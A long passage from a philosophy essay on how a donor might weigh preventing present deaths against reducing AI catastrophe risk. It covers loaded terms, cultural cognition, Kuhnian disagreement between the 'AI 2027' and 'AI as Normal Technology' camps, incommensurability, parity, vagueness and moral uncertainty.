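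These arguments do not imply that every credence is a disguised value judgement. An expert's attitude to false alarms can decide the grant only if the range of defensible estimates of d includes the break-even reduction. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values can help determine how much evidence is enough but cannot serve as evidence themselves. Ana may ask for a better study because 1,000 lives depend on the answer, but she may not lower her estimate of d because she dislikes where the money would go.

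### Loaded terms

Words such as "harm", "risk" and "existential" can also sound descriptive while containing a value judgement. "Harm" may mean any loss of well-being, or only a loss that somebody wrongfully causes. If a company copies an artist's work without permission, the artist may lose no income and still have a complaint, so two people who agree on every consequence could report different amounts of present harm. "Risk" can mean the probability of a bad outcome, that probability multiplied by the size of the loss, or a danger that deserves a response.

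The meaning of "existential" affects which spending counts as catastrophe prevention. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, as when a superintelligent system escapes control and kills everyone. An accumulative one builds through smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability, which weaken institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse of society.

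Someone who thinks only of decisive catastrophes will treat work on misinformation as spending on present harms, but on Kasirzadeh's account it may also reduce existential risk. Suppose option A prevents its 1,000 deaths and also repairs institutions, lowering the chance of an accumulative catastrophe by 1 in 8 million. Its value then doubles to 2,000 expected lives saved. If it lowered that chance by about 1 in 1.1 million instead, it would be as good as option B with d at 1 in a million. Whether A would have any such effect is a factual question, but people who define "existential" narrowly are unlikely to ask it.

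In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposes a way to detect merely verbal disagreement. The parties stop using the contested word and see whether they still disagree about anything. Ana and Ben could each estimate the chance that misinformation contributes to a permanent collapse by 2100, instead of arguing over whether it is an existential risk.

People forecasting a collapse need to agree on what counts as one. For its adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute set numerical thresholds for population and economic output. The thresholds made the forecasts comparable, but they excluded a permanent worldwide dictatorship over billions of people, which many philosophers would call an existential catastrophe. The forecast is factual once the definition is fixed, but deciding which disasters to include involves a judgement about what makes a future worth having.

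### When values influence belief

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, argues that people tend to form factual beliefs that fit the values of the groups they belong to. He calls this cultural cognition. For *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman sorted Americans by their attitudes to hierarchy and individualism. They then asked participants to judge an invented expert with impressive credentials, and varied his position on climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns. Participants were much more willing to accept his expertise when he took the position common among people with their values.

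Skill with numbers may not stop people's values from affecting how they read evidence. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues showed people results from a fictional skin cream trial. In one version, 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream got better, compared with 107 of the 128 who did not. The cream looks effective because 223 is larger than 107, but the recovery rate was 75 per cent with it and 84 per cent without it. Numerate participants were better at spotting this. When the same figures described how a ban on carrying concealed handguns affected crime, numerate participants did much better if the right answer suited their politics.

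Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* that such experiments rarely separate values from prior beliefs. Someone who already has reason to think a claim false should look harder at a study that supports it. The same problem arises with the invented expert, since it can be reasonable to doubt the competence of someone who seems to have got an important question wrong.

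None of these experiments concerned AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people most worried about AI takeover as a small world with close personal ties, and critics of the technology industry have their own communities. Such ties make cultural cognition plausible on both sides, but they do not show that either side is wrong.

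If values influence beliefs, moral persuasion may change more than one input. Suppose that adopting Ben's moral weight also led Ana to trust the experts he trusts, and so to accept his estimate of 1 in a million. She would then score B at 8,000, rather than the 80 she would reach by changing only her moral weight.

### Deep disagreement

In their disputes so far, Ana and Ben have shared standards for judging evidence. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin described what happens when people lack such standards. He claimed that argument works only against a background of shared beliefs and shared ways of settling questions. A deep disagreement is a clash between the commitments that make up this background. His examples are abortion and policies that favour members of historically disadvantaged groups. People may agree about biology and still clash over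 whether a fetus has the moral standing of a person. Fogelin concluded that rational argument cannot resolve such disputes, although other kinds of persuasion might.

Andrew Lugg objected in 1986 that discussion can produce common ground as well as start from it. People can examine each other's assumptions, look for neutral evidence and build new agreements. Richard Feldman argued in 2005 that even a deadlock can be resolved rationally if both parties suspend judgement. Suspending judgement may be the right response to a theoretical question, but it does not help a donor who has to fund A or B even if she is undecided.

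A disagreement about catastrophe could be deep if one person thought a chain of theoretical argument can justify a probability and another thought only past frequencies or tested models can. More data about AI would not obviously resolve this, because they would still disagree about how to get from the data to a probability.

### Kuhn and rival scientific outlooks

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) explains more fully how such differences fit together. Kuhn called competing scientific outlooks incommensurable, which in this historical sense means that their supporters try to solve different problems, judge solutions by different standards and give different meanings to shared words. For example, chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, wanted to explain why metals resemble each other, a question their successors largely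 dropped. The word "mass" refers in Newton's physics to a quantity that never changes, but in Einstein's to one that can be converted into energy.

Donald Davidson objected in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that Kuhn describes these supposedly untranslatable outlooks perfectly well in ordinary modern English. In later work, Kuhn confined the failure of translation to small groups of connected terms. He compared a historian of science to someone who learns a second language and can understand its words even when they have no exact equivalent in the first. Kuhn also held that incommensurable theories, in his sense, can still be compared. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), he listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as standards that scientists share but apply and weigh differently. Two scientists who accept the whole list can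 therefore reasonably prefer different theories given the same results.

These standards are values of a sort, but they concern what makes a good theory, not whose life matters. A substitution test that lists only credences and moral weights has no place for disagreement about them.

### "Normal technology" and *AI 2027*

Two accounts of the future of AI, both published in April 2025, test these ideas. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass human abilities. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because people and institutions need time to put inventions to use. The dispute matters to a donor considering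 option B because it concerns both how likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone can give a useful probability for it.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". Its writers, who also wrote *AI 2027*, expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to overcome most of the obstacles that the essay describes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, agree that the gap is wide. They argue that each worldview is a tightly connected set of assumptions, vocabulary, readings of evidence, methods, predictions and possibly values. Combining parts of both into a middle position risks contradiction, because the two rest on different accounts of how technology changes society.

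All three of Kuhn's differences appear in the exchange. The *AI 2027* team think a forecaster should be able to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, and count the lack of such a scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think detailed scenarios are useful only to people who already hold the other worldview, because so much depends on choices that societies have yet to make. The two sides also mean different things by human ability. The *AI 2027* team argue that there was no evolutionary pressure for people to be as good as possible at forecasting elections, so machines could do much better. Narayanan and Kapoor count the tools people use, including AI, as part of human ability, so better machines would often improve human ability too.

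They even disagree about how to read evidence on the present.

| Evidence | Narayanan and Kapoor's reading | AI Futures Project's reading |
|---|---|---|
| In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI | It took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, so use is still shallow | Hours are a poor measure, because one short session could shape a government's tariffs |
| Many doctors use AI | Much of this is dictation, and only 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024 | In one study, 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, without waiting for hospitals to approve it |
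| Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop | Safety limits how fast AI can learn from the real world | Teenagers learn to drive in months, so AI may only need to learn more efficiently |

Some of this is ordinary factual disagreement. The figures for doctors come from different surveys, and a better survey could show which are more accurate. The disagreement in the first row is harder to settle, because both sides accept the figures but disagree about what to measure.

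### "Speculative" risks and the cost of mistakes

The Knight essay calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, a speculative risk. A risk is speculative in this sense if its true probability may be zero and further research could establish whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the question. The essay contrasts such risks with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mainly from events that have not yet happened.

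The AI Futures Project answers that the distinction is incoherent, because someone with perfect knowledge of the future would give nuclear war a probability of either 0 or 100 per cent too. Ordinary forecasters also disagree widely about it. On one forecasting site, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16 to 40 per cent. This shows that the line between the two cases is blurred, but they can still differ, since researchers can have better prospects of resolving one uncertainty than the other.

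The dispute is also about how much harm a mistake would do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that F is high, because drastic measures to prevent a superintelligence from escaping control would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal, for instance by increasing inequality. *AI 2027* emphasises M. It recalls that in March 2020 some commentators considered a global coronavirus pandemic too speculative to worry about, and argues that governments should have acted on their best guess before it was too late. If a policy would do as much damage in a false alarm as it would prevent in a real emergency, the threshold for adopting it is a credence of 50 per cent. If it would do a thousandth as much damage, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent.

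However, the formula cannot capture the whole dispute, because it needs a value for p. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper foundation, as there is neither a group of similar past events nor a precise model from which to derive them. *AI 2027* still calls for decision-makers to use expert judgement and common sense, and objects to treating deep uncertainty as proof of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat it as proof of safety either, and recommend research to reduce it, along with general preparations that would help in many kinds of emergency. The two sides differ over whether a rough number should guide policy, which is a disagreement about standards of evidence.

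### Agreement about the next few years

Two months before Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about the missing middle ground, Kapoor, *AI 2027*'s Thomas Larsen and others spent a two-day workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In November 2025 both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade, that it would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI might still fail at booking a flight by the end of 2029.

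The signatories also supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a ban on giving current systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure. Most of these measures would do limited harm if the predicted catastrophe never came, so even a low estimated probability of catastrophe is enough to justify them. Audits and whistleblower protection would also help expose ordinary misconduct, so people can support them without accepting a forecast of superintelligence.

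All five forecasters expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, within a few years, but they disagreed about what high scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tests are poor measures of real work and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* also allows for a gap between test scores and real work, but a smaller one, and treats some of the tests as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

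When people agree on forecasts, they also learn less from the results. Suppose someone gives a 5 per cent credence to an imminent intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability as AI improves AI, and is 90 per cent sure that AI will pass a particular test. Even if an explosion would guarantee a pass, seeing one can raise the credence to at most 0.05/0.9, or about 5.6 per cent. People whose worldviews lead to the same predictions for the next three years cannot easily test those worldviews against each other in that time, even if they understand each other perfectly.

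### Reading an unexpected result

In November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the acceleration very unexpected. Every *AI 2027* author who contributed to the update now thought that an AI system able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

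Other evidence made faster AI progress look less certain. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers. He gives more weight to OpenAI's data on real research work, where the length of tasks AI can complete has grown much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

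Different standards of evidence can lead people who start with the same credence to different conclusions. Suppose two readers of METR's report both start with a 20 per cent credence in an intelligence explosion, which is odds of 1 to 4. One thinks the report's finding is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not, so her odds rise to 4 to 4 and her credence to 50 per cent. The other distrusts scores on well-defined tests and thinks the finding is only one and a half times as likely, so his odds rise to 1.5 to 4 and his credence to about 27 per cent. Their moral views played no part in this disagreement. To diagnose it, somebody would have to swap the weight that each reader gives to the evidence.

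### How far apart the two outlooks are

The exchange gives little support to the idea that the two sides cannot translate each other's claims. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the *AI 2027* reply talked past them, and after several readings they could not tell where they agreed with its account of human forecasting. But they also reported success with eight to ten moderated conversations, where each side could ask what the other meant. The joint statement set out both positions and the remaining disagreements in wording everyone had approved. Writing it required both sides to understand each other's terms, which makes them closer to Kuhn's bilingual speakers.

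The evidence that they use different standards is much stronger. They disagree about whether to trust benchmarks or records of everyday use, and about when a probability is too poorly grounded to guide policy. Still, these differences do not seem deep in Fogelin's sense. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it repeatedly builds better versions of itself. Narayanan repeated in *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) that the framework holds unless some such break occurs. Naam credits METR with understanding the weaknesses of its tests and trying to fix them. According to Mother Jones, a METR researcher and a sceptic both regretted how little evidence the report on Anthropic could disclose. People who want the same missing data share more standards than Fogelin's theory allows, even if they will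 weigh the data differently.

There is also little sign that opposed moral values explain the exchange. Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, quotes Narayanan as saying that existential threats are valid worries and that he is glad people study them. The argument is mainly about causes, methods and the side effects of policy. However, nobody in the exchange had to weigh present deaths against a lower chance of catastrophe. The forecasting and podcast studies have the same gap.

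Different standards do not always lead to different choices. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, and Erdil put it at around 20 per cent. They agreed that society needs a serious plan in either case. On the threshold formula, both should support a precaution whenever a miss would do more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. Their forecasts could lead them to disagree about a measure if a false alarm would do half as much harm as a miss.

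## Whether the two losses can be compared at all

Ana and Ben have always been able to rank the two options, even when they ranked them differently. Some people reject the exercise. They call present injustice and a small chance of extinction incommensurable, and conclude that it makes no sense to ask which deserves the money. Leaving aside Kuhn's use of the word for rival scientific outlooks, they could mean any of four things:

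- There is no common unit for measuring the two goods.
- Nobody may ever trade one good for the other.
- The options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either.
- The options do have a ranking, but nobody knows what it is.

### Four separate claims

*Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) traces philosophers' interest in the problem to Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans discovered that no ratio of whole numbers describes the side and the diagonal of a square. If the side is 1, the diagonal is √2, so no length fits a whole number of times into both, though the diagonal is still longer. A donor can likewise be sure that one grant does more good than another without being able to say how many times more. She can also make trade-offs without a common unit, such as giving up ten certain rescues to remove a 1 in 10 chance of extinction.

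Options can still be compared when trade-offs are banned. The philosopher James Griffin says that one value trumps another if any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second. If present claims trump future ones, A is better than B whatever d is.

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, argues that people can refuse to trade one thing for another without ranking it higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives his example of someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of having such a relationship. He doesn't think the indignation shows that companionship is worth more, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. Campaigners who will not put a price on a victim's life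 may have something similar in mind.

Elizabeth Anderson goes further and argues that some comparisons, such as a ranking of every work of art by its beauty, are neither true nor false because they serve no practical purpose. Ruth Chang replies that people sometimes do have to compare the goods Anderson discusses. Trustees dividing a budget, for example, will fund something whether or not they compare the options first.

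Incomparability is also different from ignorance. If two options are incomparable, there is no ranking to discover. When the donor knew only that d was between 1 in a billion and 1 in a million, a better study could have shown which option had the higher expected value. People can also be ignorant about moral questions. Ana might believe there is a correct weight for victims of injustice but not know what it is.

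Regret is poor evidence of incomparability. Someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate, even if she clearly prefers vanilla. Similarly, a donor who is right to fund B still has reason to grieve for the 1,000 people she did not save.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose that A's 1,000 people are victims of an injustice, and that everyone accepts a d of 1 in a million. B prevents more deaths on average, while A is certain to work and puts an end to a wrong. After long thought, Ana judges that neither option is better. She might conclude that they are equally good, but there is a way to check. Let A+ be a version of A that saves 1,010 people instead of 1,000. The argument then runs as follows:

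1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good, because anything better than A would then be better than B too.

Raz used this argument to compare a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. The argument gives a different result for Ben, who counts every death equally. He thinks the options are exactly equal when d is 1 in 8 million, so ten extra lives would then make A better.

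Ana may have mistaken a close call for a case with no answer. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) answers this worry with examples in which ignorance seems unlikely. You can judge that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than a cup of tea, and that making the tea slightly more fragrant would not change this. It is hard to see what fact about your own taste you could be missing. Likewise, a committee that has studied every paper by two philosophers may have positive evidence that neither has shown more talent.

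A donor is in a weaker position than the tea drinker, because she has no special authority over which grant is morally better. But Chang has a more abstract version of the argument that does not rely on a verdict about any particular pair. Adapted to the donor's choice, it assumes that two extra lives could never take A from being worse than B to being better. Suppose A is worse than B if it saves one person and better if it saves a million, and the number rises by one at a time. If A were always either worse or better, a single extra life would at some point take it from worse to better, which contradicts the assumption. So at some number A is neither. The options cannot be equal at that number, because then one life fewer would make A worse and one more would make it better, so two extra lives would take A from worse to better.

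Ben can reject the starting claim. When d is 1 in a million, he thinks A is worse than B if A saves 7,999 people and better if A saves 8,001. This doesn't seem strange to him, because he is counting lives. The argument therefore has force only for people who already think that A and B offer different kinds of good.

### Clear cases and the band between them

Even people who think the two losses can't be compared have to admit that some comparisons are easy. Chang points out that a "nominal" example of one kind of good can almost always be compared with a "notable" example of another. For instance, preventing human extinction is plainly better than preventing one headache today, and so is saving a million people from injustice rather than lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion trillion. At most, then, there is a band of values of d for which the question has no determinate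 answer.

To see how wide such a band might be, let w be the weight of a death from injustice relative to a death in the catastrophe. Suppose Ana thinks any weight from 1 to 20 is reasonable and none is better supported than the others. A's score is then 1,000 × w, which ranges from 1,000 to 20,000.

| Cut in risk (d) | Score of B | Weights that make B better | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | None | A is better |
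| 1 in 2 million | 4,000 | Below 4 | No determinate answer |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | Below 8 | No determinate answer |
| 1 in 500,000 | 16,000 | Below 16 | No determinate answer |
| 1 in 200,000 | 40,000 | All | B is better |

The band runs from 1 in 8 million to 1 in 400,000. If d is 1 in a million, raising the number of people A saves from 1,000 to 1,010 still leaves A better on some weights and worse on others. A would be better on every weight if it saved more than 8,000 people, and worse on every weight if it saved fewer than 400.

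Someone could insist that no increase in d would ever make B better. The relation between the options would then be what philosophers call persistent, meaning that it would hold however much one of them improved. Chang considers such cases implausible in general, because even when neither of two careers is better, a large enough rise in salary can make one better.

### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

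There are three main accounts of what happens inside the band. Raz holds that the options cannot be compared. Chang calls two options "incomparable" only if no positive relation holds between them, and argues that many hard cases are not like this. She proposes a fourth positive relation, being "on a par", in addition to "better", "worse" and "equally good".

Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. She considers a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, and ends with Talentlessi, who is so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative. Chang claims that one small change of this kind cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, he is also comparable with the sculptor just above him,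 and so on up to Michelangelo.

Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet taking grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. Similarly, a series of small changes might turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one.

Chang also acknowledges an exception to her principle that matters to people who reject aggregation. Suppose that nobody may balance one person's loss against another's. An outcome that gives two people 10 and 9 units of well-being is then incomparable with one that gives them 9 and 10. Raising the 9 in the second outcome to 10 makes that outcome better than the first, so a small change has made the two comparable.

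The economist and philosopher John Broome defends the third account in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book. Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, because "bald" has no exact boundary. Broome thinks "better" is vague in the same way. Each weight from 1 to 20 would be one acceptable way to make it precise. "B is better" is definitely true if it holds on every acceptable weight, definitely false if it holds on none, and neither if it holds on only some.

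This account has the advantage of allowing for degrees. As d rises through the band, B does better than A on more of the weights, so the case for B gradually strengthens. If A and B were simply incomparable across the whole band, it would be harder to explain why a larger d should count in B's favour at all.

Chang objects that borderline cases of baldness and hard moral choices call for different treatment. If two people have to sort a man with thinning hair as bald or not bald, each may as well toss a coin, and they do not really disagree if they get different results. But if they have to say whether keeping a particular promise is morally better than making many people happy, tossing a coin would be absurd, because there is still something to argue about. This is a good reason to doubt that the vagueness is only in the word "better". Broome's account may still hold if morality can be vague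 in some other way, although Chang asks anyone who says so to explain how.

The small-improvement argument does not show which of these accounts is right. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that it cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts Broome's case against incomparability and describes a model that allows both incomparability and vagueness. The band can lie in the same place on all three accounts, so the donor needs to choose between them only if they imply different actions inside it.

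### Choosing inside the band

Some theories of rational choice require choosing an option that is at least as good as every alternative, and inside the band neither A nor B is. The economist Amartya Sen's weaker rule requires only that no alternative is better than the chosen option, so it permits either. It resembles maximality, which permitted either option when the evidence left d too uncertain. Chang thinks a choice can be justified only if there is a positive relation between the options. On her view, the donor can justify choosing either option if the two are on a par, but neither if they are incomparable in her strict sense.

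The three accounts also give different answers when chance is involved. A puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can be adapted to the donor. A fair coin has decided which of two envelopes contains a contract for A and which a contract for B. Taking the left envelope also saves ten more victims of injustice, whichever contract is inside. Hare argues that you should "take the sugar", here the left envelope, because it offers the same chances of A and B as the right one, plus an extra benefit.

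But if the left envelope contains A, it offers A+ while the right one offers B, and A+ is not better than B. If it contains B, it offers a slightly improved B while the right one offers A, and again the improved option is not better. So the left envelope is not better however the coin landed, and philosophers still disagree about whether the donor has to take it. If the band is due to vagueness, however, the donor clearly has to take it, because its expected score is higher by 10 × w for every weight w.

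Permission to choose either option can also lead to a loss. Suppose the donor has decided on B, with d at 1 in a million. Somebody offers to switch the money to A, and she accepts. She can then switch again, to a worse version of B that lowers the risk by only 1 in 2 million. A and the worse version are also in the band, so she accepts again. Each switch was permissible, but she now prevents 4,000 expected deaths instead of 8,000. Somebody could then charge her a fee to return to the original B and repeat the cycle, an arrangement philosophers call a money pump.

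Broome discusses a similar sequence using Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother in occupied France and leaving to join the Free French Forces. If vagueness explains the band, the donor has definitely made a mistake, because Monday's switch was right only if w is at least 8, and Tuesday's only if w is at most 4. There may still be no answer to which switch was wrong. If the options are strictly incomparable, Broome thinks she may have done nothing wrong, and that her only protection is the tendency to stick to a decision unless she reconsiders it. Rabinowicz would say the two preferences are permissible separately but not together, because they form a circle with her preference for the better version of B. Broome replies that Rabinowicz would still have to explain why circular preferences are wrong without appealing to losses like this one.

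Chang offers commitment as another form of protection. When people's existing reasons do not settle a choice, she thinks they can create new ones by committing themselves to an option. If the donor commits herself on Monday to the 1,000 victims, she has an additional reason to refuse Tuesday's offer. Broome accepts that commitments may do this but points out that people can also drift into a decision without committing themselves. A commitment is also easier to defend when choosing a career than when choosing between grants, since the people who will die if the donor stays with A have not agreed to be bound by her commitment.

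The donor could avoid the loss more simply by choosing one weight in the range and using it for every grant. With a weight of 10 she would accept Monday's offer and refuse Tuesday's. With a weight of 6 she would keep the original B. Chang would deny that picking a number reveals which option is better, but she accepts that people who have to act may reasonably adopt a more precise standard.

### Why disagreement does not prove incomparability

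Suppose Ana settles on a weight of 20 and Ben keeps his weight of 1. Ana's break-even reduction is then 1 in 400,000 and Ben's is 1 in 8 million, so they choose differently whenever d is between those figures. This disagreement does not show that the options are incomparable, because Ana and Ben can each rank every version of A against every version of B. Someone who is unsure which of them is right also has to compare what is at stake on each view.

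Two trustees who agree on all the facts and both accept every weight from 1 to 20 might fund different options without disagreeing about anything. Swapping their credences, weights or decision rules would change nothing, because these are the same for both. The substitution test works only if each person's inputs determine a choice, and they do not when the better option depends on which weight in that range is used.

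### What a disagreement about values is

When d is 1 in a million, Ana chooses A and Ben chooses B. They differ only over how much a death from injustice should count, and philosophers disagree about what kind of disagreement this is.

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks of them. If these facts include a single correct weight, at least one of the two is wrong. If that weight is 5, both are wrong, although Ben has still chosen the better option. If instead any weight from 1 to 20 is acceptable, both have claimed a precision that does not exist. A person can be wrong without being to blame, since two careful scientists can reach incompatible conclusions from the evidence available to them.

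Expressivists agree with Stevenson that moral judgements express attitudes rather than state facts, so for them Ana and Ben disagree in attitude. Simon Blackburn, a later expressivist, argues that calling a moral view mistaken is itself a moral judgement. Ana and Ben can therefore each sincerely call the other mistaken, even though, on their view, no moral fact is independent of everyone's attitudes.

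Relativists think that moral claims are true or false only relative to a set of standards. Gilbert Harman compared them to claims about motion. A passenger can be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground, and neither description is uniquely correct. If "A is better" means "A is better by the speaker's standards", Ana and Ben can both be right. But then they may not disagree, because each is only saying what is better by their own standards.

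In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), Max Kölbel argues that two people can disagree, one believing a claim and the other its denial, without either making a mistake, because the truth of the claim depends on the perspective of the person who holds it. This is plausible for disagreements about whether a dish is tasty, but harder to accept for disagreements about whom to save. If Ana thinks that funding B would be the worse choice, learning that Ben has made no mistake from his own perspective gives her no reason to approve the grant.

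### Arguing about values

On all of these views, people who disagree about values can still argue about them. People seldom know everything that their own values imply, and an argument can show them. A. J. Ayer came close to denying that values can be argued about. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he held that people can argue about a moral question only if they already share a system of values, and that they are then arguing about the facts.

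Ana's weight of 20, for example, implies that she should save one victim of injustice rather than 19 victims of an accident. If she cannot accept this, she has a reason to lower the weight, and below 8 she would choose B without having learned anything new about catastrophes. Ben's weight of 1 implies that preventing 1,000 deaths from a factory owner's deliberate poisoning is no more important than preventing 1,000 deaths from a natural disease. If he thinks the poisoning matters more, he has to raise his weight, and above 8 he would choose A. Philosophers use the same method when they test theories of aggregation on the driverless train or on Ted and the New Yorkers.

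A realist can see this method as a way of looking for the truth, while an expressivist can see it as a way of making attitudes fit together. A relativist can use it to work out what a person's standards require, and can use it with two people as far as their standards overlap. Ana's and Ben's standards overlap a good deal, since both think that every death matters and that saving more people is better, other things being equal.

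Ana and Ben may still disagree after using the method. Ana could accept that she should save one victim of injustice rather than 19 victims of an accident. If her other judgements also fit a weight of 20, Ben cannot accuse her of inconsistency. A realist would still say that at least one of them is wrong about the weight, but that would not help the trustees work out which one, and they have only one budget to spend.

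## Choosing when moral views have no agreed common scale

A person who is unsure which moral view is correct, a state philosophers call moral uncertainty, faces much the same problem as two trustees who can't agree on one. Suppose a single donor now controls the budget and accepts that option B lowers the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in a million. Her credence is 0.6 in Ana's original view, on which a death in the catastrophe counts a tenth as much as a certain death now, and 0.4 in Ben's, on which every death counts equally. Option A scores 1,000 on both views, while B scores 800 on Ana's and 8,000 on Ben's.

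The donor can look for a common scale and add up the scores, or she can give each view some control over the decision without comparing them.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, apply the idea of expected value to moral views. An option's choiceworthiness on a view is how strongly that view supports choosing it. The donor multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each view by her credence in the view, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total:

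A: 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 1,000

B: 0.6 × 800 + 0.4 × 8,000 = 3,680

She therefore chooses B, although she thinks A is probably better. She loses only 200 if she chooses B and Ana's view is correct, compared with 7,000 if she chooses A and Ben's view is correct.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that people should treat moral uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about facts. They imagine Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat any animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to find out which one she had before deciding what to eat, which seems bizarre.

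Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, reject the analogy. They think that what someone ought to do can depend on her factual evidence but not on which moral views she finds plausible. On their account, the donor should choose A if Ana's view is true and B if Ben's is true. They may be right, but their position gives her no way to choose while she is unsure.

### Where a common scale could come from

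The calculation assumes that a certain death now counts the same on both views. But we could also write Ana's view by giving a death in the catastrophe its normal weight and a certain death ten times that weight. Every ranking on her view stays the same, but A scores 10,000 and B scores 8,000, so the difference between them grows from 200 to 2,000.

| What the scale holds equal | Ana's view: A's lead | Ben's view: B's lead | Credence in Ana's view needed to choose A | Choice at 0.6 |
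|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of preventing a certain death | 200 | 7,000 | Above 97% | B |
| The value of preventing a death in the catastrophe | 2,000 | 7,000 | Above 78% | B |
| The stakes of this choice | 1 | 1 | Above 50% | A |

A donor who is 90 per cent confident in Ana's view would choose B on the scale in the top row and A on the other two. If she is 60 per cent confident and gives both views equal stakes, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

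*Moral Uncertainty* describes the same difficulty in comparing utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The extra weight could mean that prioritarians care more than utilitarians about the badly off, or that they care less about everyone else.

The two theories also can't be put on a common scale by giving the same value to saving a life in both, because the exchange rate would depend on whose life is saved. Suppose a drug would give a 16-year-old nine more years. A utilitarian counts this as 9 units. A prioritarian who values a life by the square root of its length counts it as √25 − √16, or 1 unit, so one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units. If the patient is 64, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54 units, so one prioritarian unit is worth about 16.5 utilitarian units.

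The reasons behind a view can justify one scale over another. Ana gives extra weight to the deaths of people who are certain to die without help because she thinks they have stronger claims. That suggests adding weight to their deaths and leaving deaths in the catastrophe at the weight Ben gives them, as in the middle row of the table. If Ana thought instead that possible victims had unusually weak claims, the top row would fit better.

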